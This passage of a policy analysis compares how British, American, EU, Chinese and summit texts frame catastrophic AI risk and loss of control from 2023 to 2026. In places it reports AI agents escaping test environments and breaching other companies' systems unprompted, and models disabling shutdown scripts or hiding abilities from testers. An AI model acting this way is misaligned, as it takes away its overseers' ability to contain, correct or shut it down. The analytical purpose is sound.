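The case for treating the incidents as ordinary security failures rests mostly on HCWS314 itself. It reports that staff had lowered safeguards or misconfigured environments, that known measures would have helped, and that the agents in the institute's own tests had internet access by design. On this view, citing the incidents as early signs of lost control makes a management problem look like a new kind of danger.

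But ordinary security measures are designed to stop an attacker trying to get in, whereas here the operators' own tool found ways out that they had not foreseen. Narayan conceded this when he wrote that the standard of security needed to contain AI would have to rise with its capabilities.

The institute, which exists to test dangerous models, made mistakes, and so did OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the world's most experienced developers. If they did not apply best practice, the fact that it exists is limited comfort. On 26 September, less than three weeks after the statement, Ahmed's magazine *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had said its agents had escaped a secure test environment again and that it was pausing training for a second time.

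On this evidence, the incidents were security failures of a new type. They show that capable agents will sometimes cross boundaries their operators thought were in place, but not that such agents would resist a determined effort to stop them. The institute contained its own incident within about an hour of discovering it.

### Warnings alongside a growth policy

Before he described the incidents in HCWS314, Narayan wrote that AI could drive "a new era of economic growth" and that Britain should not watch "the next technological revolution happen elsewhere". In his December interviews he said he feared that AI might cause human extinction and also argued that Britain should develop its own, two positions that can seem hard to reconcile.

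The government's best answer is that using existing AI and developing self-improving AI are different activities. A hospital that uses an existing model to read scans adds little to the risk of runaway self-improvement, which arises in a few laboratories, most of them American. A state can encourage the first activity and try to restrain the second, much as it can promote nuclear medicine and oppose nuclear proliferation. But neither Narayan nor Burnham made this distinction. They said that Britain should seize the opportunities and manage the risks, as if both came from the same activity. The answer also becomes weaker if Britain builds its own frontier systems.

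Those few laboratories are also the reason Burnham needs other countries. As of early December, the institute was due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The White House has reportedly warned G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules.

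## Opportunity and competition: later summits and the United States

American officials who resist global rules on AI usually worry about a different danger from the one Burnham described. In the opportunity frame, the danger is missing the benefits, as when a hospital lacks a tool that would have caught a cancer. Too much caution is the cause, and faster adoption is the remedy. In the competition frame, the danger is losing to a rival, usually China, and the remedy is to build faster and remove whatever slows developers down. An official can use either frame without denying that AI could cause a catastrophe.

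Governments that push catastrophic risk aside leave it out, place it below other priorities, or deny it. The countries that endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration of February 2026 left it out of the text, which uses neither "risk" nor "safety". In an executive order of June 2026, President Trump acknowledged "new national security considerations" only after praising American innovation and condemning burdensome regulation. That September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Leaving a danger out is the easiest of these to reverse, because a minister can raise it in the next speech without contradicting the last one, whereas a president who has called it a hoax would have to retract that claim or contradict it.

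### Paris and New Delhi

France hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and named it for "action" instead of safety. The hosts used "action" to mean AI adoption, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank. France welcomed more than 1,000 people, compared with Britain's cap of 100 at Bletchley, and announced over €109 billion in investment commitments.

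Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the closing statement. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), they called AI "a major paradigm shift" and aimed to bridge digital divides. They named two of the eight risks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the baseline here, promising to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information and to study AI's effects on jobs. They didn't mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but treated safety mainly as the work of those earlier meetings. CSIS's conclusion that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents is therefore slightly too strong.

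The United States and Britain declined to sign. The Law Gazette quoted a British spokesperson as saying that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". The United States gave no official reasons, but according to CSIS, it reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Headlines such as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* paired the two refusals, although Britain objected that the text included too little about danger. Britain's explanation fits the renaming of its AI Safety Institute three days later, but a wish to stay close to Washington would also fit the timing.

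A country could also be very worried about catastrophe and still refuse to sign. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, had urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious.

India hosted the fourth summit a year later, the first in the Global South. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported the declaration together with "a $200 billion boost". The declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) covers seven subjects, including access to computing, skills and energy efficiency. On a strict count, it mentions none of the eight baseline risks. The closest it comes is a passage on reskilling workers, which implies that some jobs will change or disappear, and a remark that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important. The word "voluntary" appears ten times.

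Both Britain and the United States endorsed this text, along with China, Russia, Iran and Israel. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) reports endorsements from more than 90 countries and international organisations. A group that large will struggle to agree on a specific danger, but its size doesn't fully explain the wording, since the Bletchley signatories, including the United States and China, had agreed on "catastrophic" harm.

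The omission also does not show what the endorsing governments believed. An Indian minister wrote a foreword to the second *International AI Safety Report*, which appeared the same month and discusses loss of control at length. India's government was willing to be associated with a technical report that detailed the risks, but left them out of the summit declaration.

### The G7 comes full circle

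The G7, a group of seven large democracies, changed in a similar way. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, an analysis for the legal website Lawfare, traced the group's AI texts over a decade. From 2016 to 2022 they mostly described benefits, with some attention to bias, privacy and misuse. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, G7 governments began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers. The code included testing for biological threats and evaluating whether models could replicate themselves. The 2024 texts covered both risks and benefits. The leaders' *Statement on AI for Prosperity* of June 2025 did not contain the word "safety".

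The dangers the leaders described in 2025 were mainly pressure on power grids and "risks of disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution". The quoted phrase is an unusually pure example of the opportunity frame because it treats being left out of the AI boom as the risk. Kraus notes that the leaders did not mention deepfake fraud or AI-powered biological threats.

Kraus found the same shift elsewhere, which strengthens his case because counting one word in one statement would be weak evidence. For example, a 2025 summary of NATO's plan for adopting new technology described some "acquisition and procedural risks" as inherent in moving fast. He also listed exceptions, including new US state laws and joint testing by safety institutes. His analysis is more persuasive about the direction of change than about its causes.

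Kraus considers Trump's return a major cause, but it can't be the only one, because France changed its position a year before the American election. France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, a former French digital minister, warned that compliance costs could kill the company. The opportunity and competition frames become more attractive to a country once it has its own developer to protect.

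### American policy from Biden to Trump

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he wrote that AI held "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". The perils he listed were fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and risks to national security. The first of his eight principles was that AI must be safe and secure, which he said required testing systems before people used them.

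In his executive order, Biden described the risks most relevant to catastrophe in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. His examples were making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The last is an early official description of active loss of control, and is more specific than the Bletchley phrase "issues of control". But few members of the public read such definitions, and Biden did not use "catastrophic" in the order's opening statement of purpose or its principles.

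Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The words "harmful" and "barriers" in these titles refer to the previous administration's policies.

Vance made the fullest public case for the new approach at the Paris summit on 11 February. He said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: keeping American AI the global gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and making AI's growth good for workers. In his best-known line, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), he said the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about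 safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

Vance gave safety concerns a lower priority but acknowledged that they still existed. He also warned other countries that partnering with authoritarian states for cheap technology meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as DW reported. He described the threat from a foreign government in the language of permanent loss of freedom that others reserve for runaway machines.

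The AI Action Plan of July 2025 addresses catastrophic risk more than its reputation suggests. The administration presented it as a plan to win a race, and included a section on removing "red tape and onerous regulation". It also called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a widely used federal guide to AI risk. But it told agencies to evaluate whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and to tighten screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It also proposed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack.

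The administration gave a different reason for that research than the British papers did. It wrote that unpredictable systems were hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan therefore presents control as a way to make AI more useful and describes no scenario in which people lose it, though scientists might run the same experiments for either reason.

Trump issued his first detailed order on frontier models almost a year later, on 2 June 2026. The White House published it as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The table compares the three American texts with the baseline list.

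| Baseline risk | Order 14110, October 2023 | Action Plan, July 2025 | Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and crime | Fraud; labelling of AI content | Deepfakes as false evidence in court | Computer crime |
| Influence and manipulation | Disinformation | Foreign influence through rivals' models | Absent |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | The main subject |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named | Named | Absent |
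| Unreliable systems | AI should "function as intended" | Unpredictable behaviour | Absent |
| Loss of control | Evasion of human oversight | Research on control; no scenario | Absent |
| Labour market | Displaced workers | Retraining | Absent |
| Human autonomy | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Biden's order covers seven of the eight. Trump's Action Plan covers six, or seven if research on control counts. The sharpest narrowing therefore came with Trump's 2026 order, partly because an order on cyber defence has less need to discuss jobs than a national strategy does. But the order also determines which models the government examines. Officials designate a "covered frontier model" by its hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but mediocre at breaking into computers could fall outside the scheme.

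### An unpublished testing framework

Trump had nearly signed a similar order on 21 May. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he cancelled the ceremony because he disliked the draft, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before its developer gave it to other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allowed 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Participation is voluntary, and Trump stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised compulsory licensing. The White House added on social media that oversight of all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

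Officials had 60 days to design the framework. On 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, a White House official said the tests were ready. The official did not immediately explain what the tests measured or how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, which revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

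There is good reason to keep the hacking benchmark secret, because publishing it would help attackers and companies that want to train their models to pass it. Trump's order requires officials to classify the benchmark, but it doesn't require them to classify the voluntary framework, which concerns how companies and the government deal with each other.

A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the AI review framework to be published. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. In Paris, Vance had warned that restrictions on AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents" (The Post Millennial, *JD Vance lays out plan for American AI dominance at Paris summit*). A framework that only the largest companies have read could have the same effect.

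### From "hoax" to guardrails: autumn 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the internet. Altman supported the call that weekend. Trump responded on Monday in posts on Truth Social, his social network.

Trump wrote that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He blamed a conspiracy against AI and data centres, and said only China was happy about it. That afternoon he telephoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference, and assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*,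 described the president as rewriting a complex debate in the language of his older political quarrels, adding AI fears to a list of hoaxes that already included the Russia investigation and climate change.

Taken literally, Trump's words were a denial of every harm from AI, including the hacking that his own order addressed. He contradicted this the same day by taking credit for having stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. His claim about China was also doubtful, because Euronews' *Enter the Hoax Buster* (2026) reported that both Europe and China were calling for guardrails.

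Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but people who argue against their own financial interest are usually more credible for it. The suspicion makes sense only if the rules would hurt competitors more than the companies that asked for them, which was Vance's point about incumbents. In his question, Trump instead assumed that strong rules would ruin the companies asking for them.

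Three weeks after dismissing the dangers of AI, Trump set up a task force on it. On 4 October he announced the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (*Washington Examiner*, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026).

In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

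In about two months, Trump went from denying the risk to accepting, by November, that AI had bad elements and that some limits might be reasonable. How much he would limit AI still depended on competition with China. He did not say whether the bad elements included loss of control, and he never explicitly withdrew the word "hoax". His policy changed less than his language, since he had already ordered voluntary tests in June, and these are a guardrail without robust regulation.

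### A divided administration

Public evidence of a split inside the administration is limited, but officials plainly did not all describe the risk in the same way. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting and warned them about the model's apparent ability to find weaknesses in the world's software. Before the May draft, some officials publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. The FDA, the American drug regulator, must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. Both the draft and the signed order ruled out a similar requirement for AI.

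Trump's adviser David Sacks had blamed AI alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed the president after the September posts, according to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026).

These positions may be closer than they sound. A person can believe both that AI will help criminals break into banks and that a machine takeover is fantasy, and most of the administration's actions are consistent with that combination. The summer's incidents are harder to reconcile with it, because AI agents broke into other companies' systems without anyone instructing them to. Officials who treat hacking and loss of control as separate subjects have to decide how to classify those incidents.

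Outside the administration, the June order won some qualified support. Democratic senator Mark Warner welcomed it but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called it a step in the right direction, though he worried that the head of the National Security Agency, who decides which models to examine, could use that discretion against companies in dispute with the government, such as Anthropic.

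### Does warning the public cost a country its lead?

The administration has a serious case, and Trump's posts are a poor guide to it. AI may speed up medical research and make roads safer, so every year of delay harms people, even if nobody can identify them. Rules written too early may also fit the technology badly. Kraus gives the example of a law that requires one round of testing for any model above a certain size, which assumes that a model stops learning once its developer releases it. Small companies often can't afford the lawyers that large ones hire to deal with such rules. "Safety" has at times been a label for disputed social policies, which gives conservatives a reason to distrust it. An authoritarian state that led in AI could also use its lead for surveillance and coercion on a scale that people elsewhere could not easily escape. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD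 Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praises Vance's speech for favoring "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new technology without first proving it harmless.

On this view the government can deal with concrete dangers quietly, through classified tests and private warnings to banks. Public talk of extinction adds nothing to security and may do harm. The argument that it costs the country its lead runs roughly as follows:

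1. The country that leads in AI will gain large economic and military advantages.
2. The United States leads, but China could overtake it.
3. Official warnings of catastrophe build support for measures that slow American developers.
4. Those measures would not slow Chinese developers.
5. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm that the warnings might prevent.
6. So American officials should avoid such warnings.

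The first premise is plausible, but some common evidence for it is about using AI rather than leading in it. Kraus cites Ukraine's claim that a drone fleet worth under $250,000, with some help from AI, did $7 billion of damage to Russian military aircraft. That shows what an army can do with cheap technology and without the world's best model. Defenders of the premise can reply that later advantages, such as finding software flaws before an enemy does, depend much more on having the best system first.

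Kraus quotes a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15 per cent. A government with a lead that large could give up some of it to be more cautious. A counterargument is that computing power is an imperfect measure of the lead. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model good enough to cause record losses in Nvidia's shares.

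The third premise is weaker. Sunak quoted the extinction statement in full in 2023 and said in the same speech that Britain would not rush to regulate, so a warning need not lead to a law. A warning can still have a financial cost, and share prices did slip on the morning of 14 September on the prospect of a slower AI build-out. But the warnings behind that fall came from company leaders, and silence from the White House would not have prevented them.

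The fourth depends on whether China would accept limits too. Altman argued that no amount of competitive pressure should justify recklessness, and asked for the government's help with "international coordination". China has endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts. Trump wrote that Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but didn't say where Xi had said so. A stronger argument for doubting coordination is that China can endorse a voluntary text without having to limit its AI development, and Kraus acknowledges that governments still lack reliable ways to verify whether a rival is keeping its commitments.

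Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise. A lead offers little protection if an American company loses control of its own system, and even a smaller disaster could end the country's advantage. Kraus suggests that basic safeguards might prevent a "Chernobyl-style" accident that would turn the public against the technology. An official who thinks such outcomes are extremely unlikely can reasonably prefer the certain benefits of speed. But that position requires an estimate of how likely they are, which the administration has not published.

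Even if all five premises were true, they would count against slowing American companies more than against informing the public. A president could say that AI might escape human control, that nobody knows how likely this is, and that binding rules would still be a mistake while China is close behind. He would then have to defend that choice to voters who knew about the risk.

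## The same words in the European Union, China and elsewhere

The European Union, the United States and China all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and officials in all three promise "safe" AI. The Manchester Compact that Burnham wants from the G20 will probably need similar wording. Signatories to such a text may be committing to different things if they mean different things by "safety" and "risk".

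Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that the same words mean different things in the European Union, the United States and China. In their account, the EU governs AI as a product that needs a certificate, the United States as a system that should work reliably, and China as a service that must not disturb social order. As evidence, they counted which words appear near each other in official texts.

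### Which words "safety" keeps company with

Guo and Zhang collected laws, executive orders and strategies from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's 2023 order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Their program joined set phrases such as "high risk" into single terms. It then moved a 15-term window along each text, one term at a time, and recorded which terms appeared in it together. For each jurisdiction, it built a network linking the terms that appeared together often enough.

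They used two measures of a term's importance. Degree centrality is the share of the other terms to which a term has links. Eigenvector centrality is high when a term's links lead to other well-connected terms, and Guo and Zhang treat it as a sign of how a government puts its aims into practice. A third measure, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), shows how closely two terms x and y go together:

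NPMI = log₂[P(x,y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x,y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x,y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 1 means the terms never appear apart, and 0 means they appear together as often as chance would predict. In the EU texts, for example, "safety" appears in 1,626 windows and "health" in 975. The published scores imply about 7,450 windows in all, so the two words would appear together in about 213 by chance. They appear together in 715, which gives a score of 0.517.

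| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | "High risk" (18 of 49 other terms) | "Risk" (19 of 49) | *Anquan*, "safety" or "security" (14 of 49) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | Conformity assessment | Education | Generated content |
| Closest neighbour of "safety" | Health (0.517) | Robustness (0.383) | Stability (0.242) |
| Windows with that neighbour that also contain "safety" | 715 of 975 | 14 of 15 | 128 of 135 |

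The European result is well supported. "Health" and "safety" appear together throughout the AI Act in the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights", which Guo and Zhang reasonably compare with the rules for machinery and medical devices.

The American result is much weaker. The window moves one term at a time, so a single mention of a word normally falls into 15 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability", the two closest neighbours, each appear in exactly 15. The finding that American officials treat safety as an engineering property therefore seems to rest on one mention of each word. By the same arithmetic, "stability" appears about nine times in the Chinese texts. It is nearly always close to *anquan*, but nine mentions are few for a conclusion about how a state understands AI.

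Guo and Zhang also call *anquan* a "super-node" that connects technical terms with political ones. But "safety" has links to 14 other terms in all three networks. Betweenness measures how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others, and *anquan* scores 0.051 in their appendix, far below "algorithm" at 0.286.

The windows may also be wider than intended. The researchers chose 15 terms to match a complex policy clause, but the American scores imply only about 2,000 windows, and Biden's order alone has many times that number of words. The program probably discarded most words before counting, in which case 15 terms could span several sentences.

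For catastrophic risk, the study's choice of texts matters more than its word counts. The most common American term is "automated system", which appears 209 times, compared with 26 for "safety", and suggests rules about software that makes decisions about jobs or benefits. The EU's list of leading terms includes "systemic risk", but none of the three lists includes a term for catastrophe, weapons or loss of control. The study mostly compares how governments regulate everyday AI.

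Guo and Zhang nevertheless make the very strong claim that the three governments lack a shared object to regulate, so technical adjustments cannot bring their rules into line. They call this "structural incommensurability". They acknowledge that officials may not enforce rules as written, and that policymakers can understand each other's texts. But a word can refer to the same thing even when different words surround it. "Fire" appears near "premium" in an insurance contract and near "exit" in a hotel notice, but it refers to the same thing in both. Likewise, testers in Brussels and Beijing can check in the same way whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

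Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, compiled public statements by American and Chinese officials and experts and found considerable overlap. People in both countries worried about systems that escape human control or rapidly improve themselves. Computer scientists at Peking University, for instance, wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would by default be catastrophic. However, Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they can show that such views exist in both countries but not how common they are. Many of the Chinese statements also come from academics who don't speak for the government.

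### The EU's "systemic risk"

Most of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. In this part, the Act mentions "safety" alongside health and rights. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, and its key term is "systemic risk".

EU lawmakers defined "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale, for example through products that other companies build on one model.

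This definition contains no severity word such as "catastrophic", so a flood of discriminatory content could qualify, as could a biological attack that killed millions. Its hedge, "reasonably foreseeable", refers to what a competent developer should expect. Hedges in British speeches, such as "some experts warn", give developers no indication of what they have to do.

The EU's AI Act mentions loss of control in recital 110, part of the preamble that explains the law's purpose but doesn't impose duties. Lawmakers attributed the concern to "international approaches", which they said had identified a need to pay attention to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They took that vague diplomatic phrase from the Bletchley Declaration, issued less than a year before the Act became law. They also listed as risks models that copy themselves or train other models.

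In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, to help companies comply with the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The experts listed loss of control alongside weapons of mass destruction as one of four risks that signatories must assess. They defined it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They didn't call the risk hypothetical or attribute the concern to anyone, because signatories have to assess it either way.

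European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in 2023, but at the Paris summit in February 2025 she announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment and said that the AI race was far from over. That May she told a budget conference that AI might approach human reasoning in 2026, although this had once been expected around 2050. She used this forecast to argue for a more flexible EU budget and didn't ask what it meant for human control.

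The EU made loss of control a compliance task in the same months that the Commission's president was talking mainly about investment. Anyone who followed only her speeches could have concluded that the EU had lost interest in the danger. By September 2026, when Trump was calling the danger a hoax, Euronews was reporting European calls for guardrails.

### *Anquan* and loss of control in China

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". The cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses both translations, "Safety" in the document's English title and "security" in the English name of TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. A Chinese writer would need more than *anquan* to explain what Britain changed when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

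The word also covers a wide range of dangers. In a 2024 standard for generative AI, which Wasil and Durgin quote, TC260 told companies to be cautious with models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. The standard also listed content that violates "core socialist values" among the main security risks, and required companies to suspend a user who enters three illegal or "unhealthy" prompts in a row, or five in a day. TC260's 2026 framework lists AI's inherent risks as including invented answers, biased algorithms and "certain countries" using export controls to cut off the supply of chips. An American official could agree with a Chinese counterpart that AI should be "safe" without agreeing that export controls are a safety risk.

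But Chinese officials also have a much less ambiguous term, *shikong* (失控), which means losing control or out of control. Uses of *shikong* and descriptions of what AI might do are better evidence of whether officials take that risk seriously than the number of times they use *anquan*.

| Text | On human control | Gravest wording |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | "Unpredictable risks" |
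| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power | AI competing with humans for control |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | "Preventing loss of control" becomes a principle | AI seeking power after a sudden leap in intelligence |
| Xi Jinping's speech, July 2026 | AI should be "always under human control" | "Abuses and malicious use" |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Out-of-control agents are a "prominent" risk | "Catastrophic risks"; risks to human survival |

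China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, the government called AI governance a task that "bears on the future of humanity" and asked for equal emphasis on development and security. It listed human control as a duty of the organisations that develop AI, alongside making systems easier to explain and predict, but didn't describe how people might lose that control.

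TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) was China's first framework to include an explicit scenario of future loss of control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. TC260 wrote that it could not rule out AI obtaining resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power. Like the British scientists' similar finding of 2023, this statement doesn't indicate how likely the scenario is. TC260 also included self-awareness, which the *International AI Safety Report* explicitly doesn't assume.

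In the 2025 revision, TC260 discussed catastrophic risks in more depth and proposed more specific remedies. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), it warned that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping such material out of training data. To prevent loss of control, it suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. This remedy assumes that developers can build a reliable off switch, which experts dispute.

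The 2026 framework relies more on reported events. TC260 cites industry reports that some models altered or disabled shutdown scripts to finish a task, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of test environments into real systems. In the preface, it writes that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement and that people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed their foresight and control. TC260 published the framework 11 weeks before Burnham warned about the same process. It also calls for research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. But it calls innovation the "first priority" in the same sentence where it promises equal emphasis on development and security.

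### How much the Chinese texts commit anyone to

None of the three frameworks is law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first as a governance "toolbox". In state broadcaster CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng compared the third to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies.

Such guidance can quickly develop into firmer requirements. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after the first framework, and that ten days after the second it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. The Straits Times reports that regulators issued joint guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and require developers to get better at detecting and blocking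 improper behaviour.

Sheehan and Singer think China publishes these texts mainly for a domestic audience, because the frameworks lead to Chinese standards and because TC260 released the second during China's cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations the following week. TC260 launched the third at the opening of the same annual event, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Sheehan and Singer still judge that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk, and that control of political content has driven most of its binding AI rules. There is also evidence that China publishes the texts mainly to impress foreigners, since they have official English translations and TC260 presented the first framework as a way to implement the 2023 initiative.

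China's leaders are less specific about AI risk than its standards committee. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He devoted more of the speech to growth, open-source technology and help for developing countries, and he opposed "overstretching the national security concept". He didn't mention extinction or explain how AI might escape control. Two months later, his minister of state security wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. This is what scholars of securitisation call a threat frame, with a foreign source of danger.

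China's foreign ministry used two more frames that week. On 14 September, after the heads of American laboratories called for slower development, its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). When a reporter asked the next day how China assessed the risks, he said he wanted to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", Xinhua reported in *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

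These two answers are compatible. The ministry accepted that AI could get out of control but did not endorse a slowdown proposed by companies in the country that leads the field. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) similarly reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as "powerful but governable". Unlike Trump's "hoax", this view treats the danger as real. It also differs from the view of the British institute's directors, who wrote in their letter that nobody knows how to make models reliably do what developers want. If they are right, neither China nor anyone else yet knows how to guarantee that AI is "always under human control".

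The phrase "human control" also doesn't specify which humans. Sheehan and Singer observe that for the Communist Party, AI escaping human control would mean AI escaping the party's control. A Western government could want, as China does, to keep AI under human control without wanting to help the party control it.

Governments may find it easier to agree on tests for extreme risks. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an analysis from a Geneva security centre, notes that the Shanghai AI Lab requires tests for extreme-risk capabilities before release, that TC260's standards take a similar approach, and that Trump ordered federal agencies in June to design a voluntary scheme for early access to models. These measures are better evidence of a shared concern than the use of the word "safety", though each government may still react differently to the same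 test result.

### Countries that do not build frontier AI

Singapore has tried to provide a place where the larger powers can agree on terms. Its safety institute hosts *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda that followed a meeting in May. The steering committee included an official from Singapore's digital development agency, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, American academics and the head of the Frontier Model Forum. The joint agenda is some evidence that Chinese and American vocabularies are less incompatible than Guo and Zhang suggest, since it should otherwise have been very difficult to write. It is weaker evidence about governments, because the contributors took part as individuals, and researchers can agree on an experiment much more easily than governments can agree on a rule.

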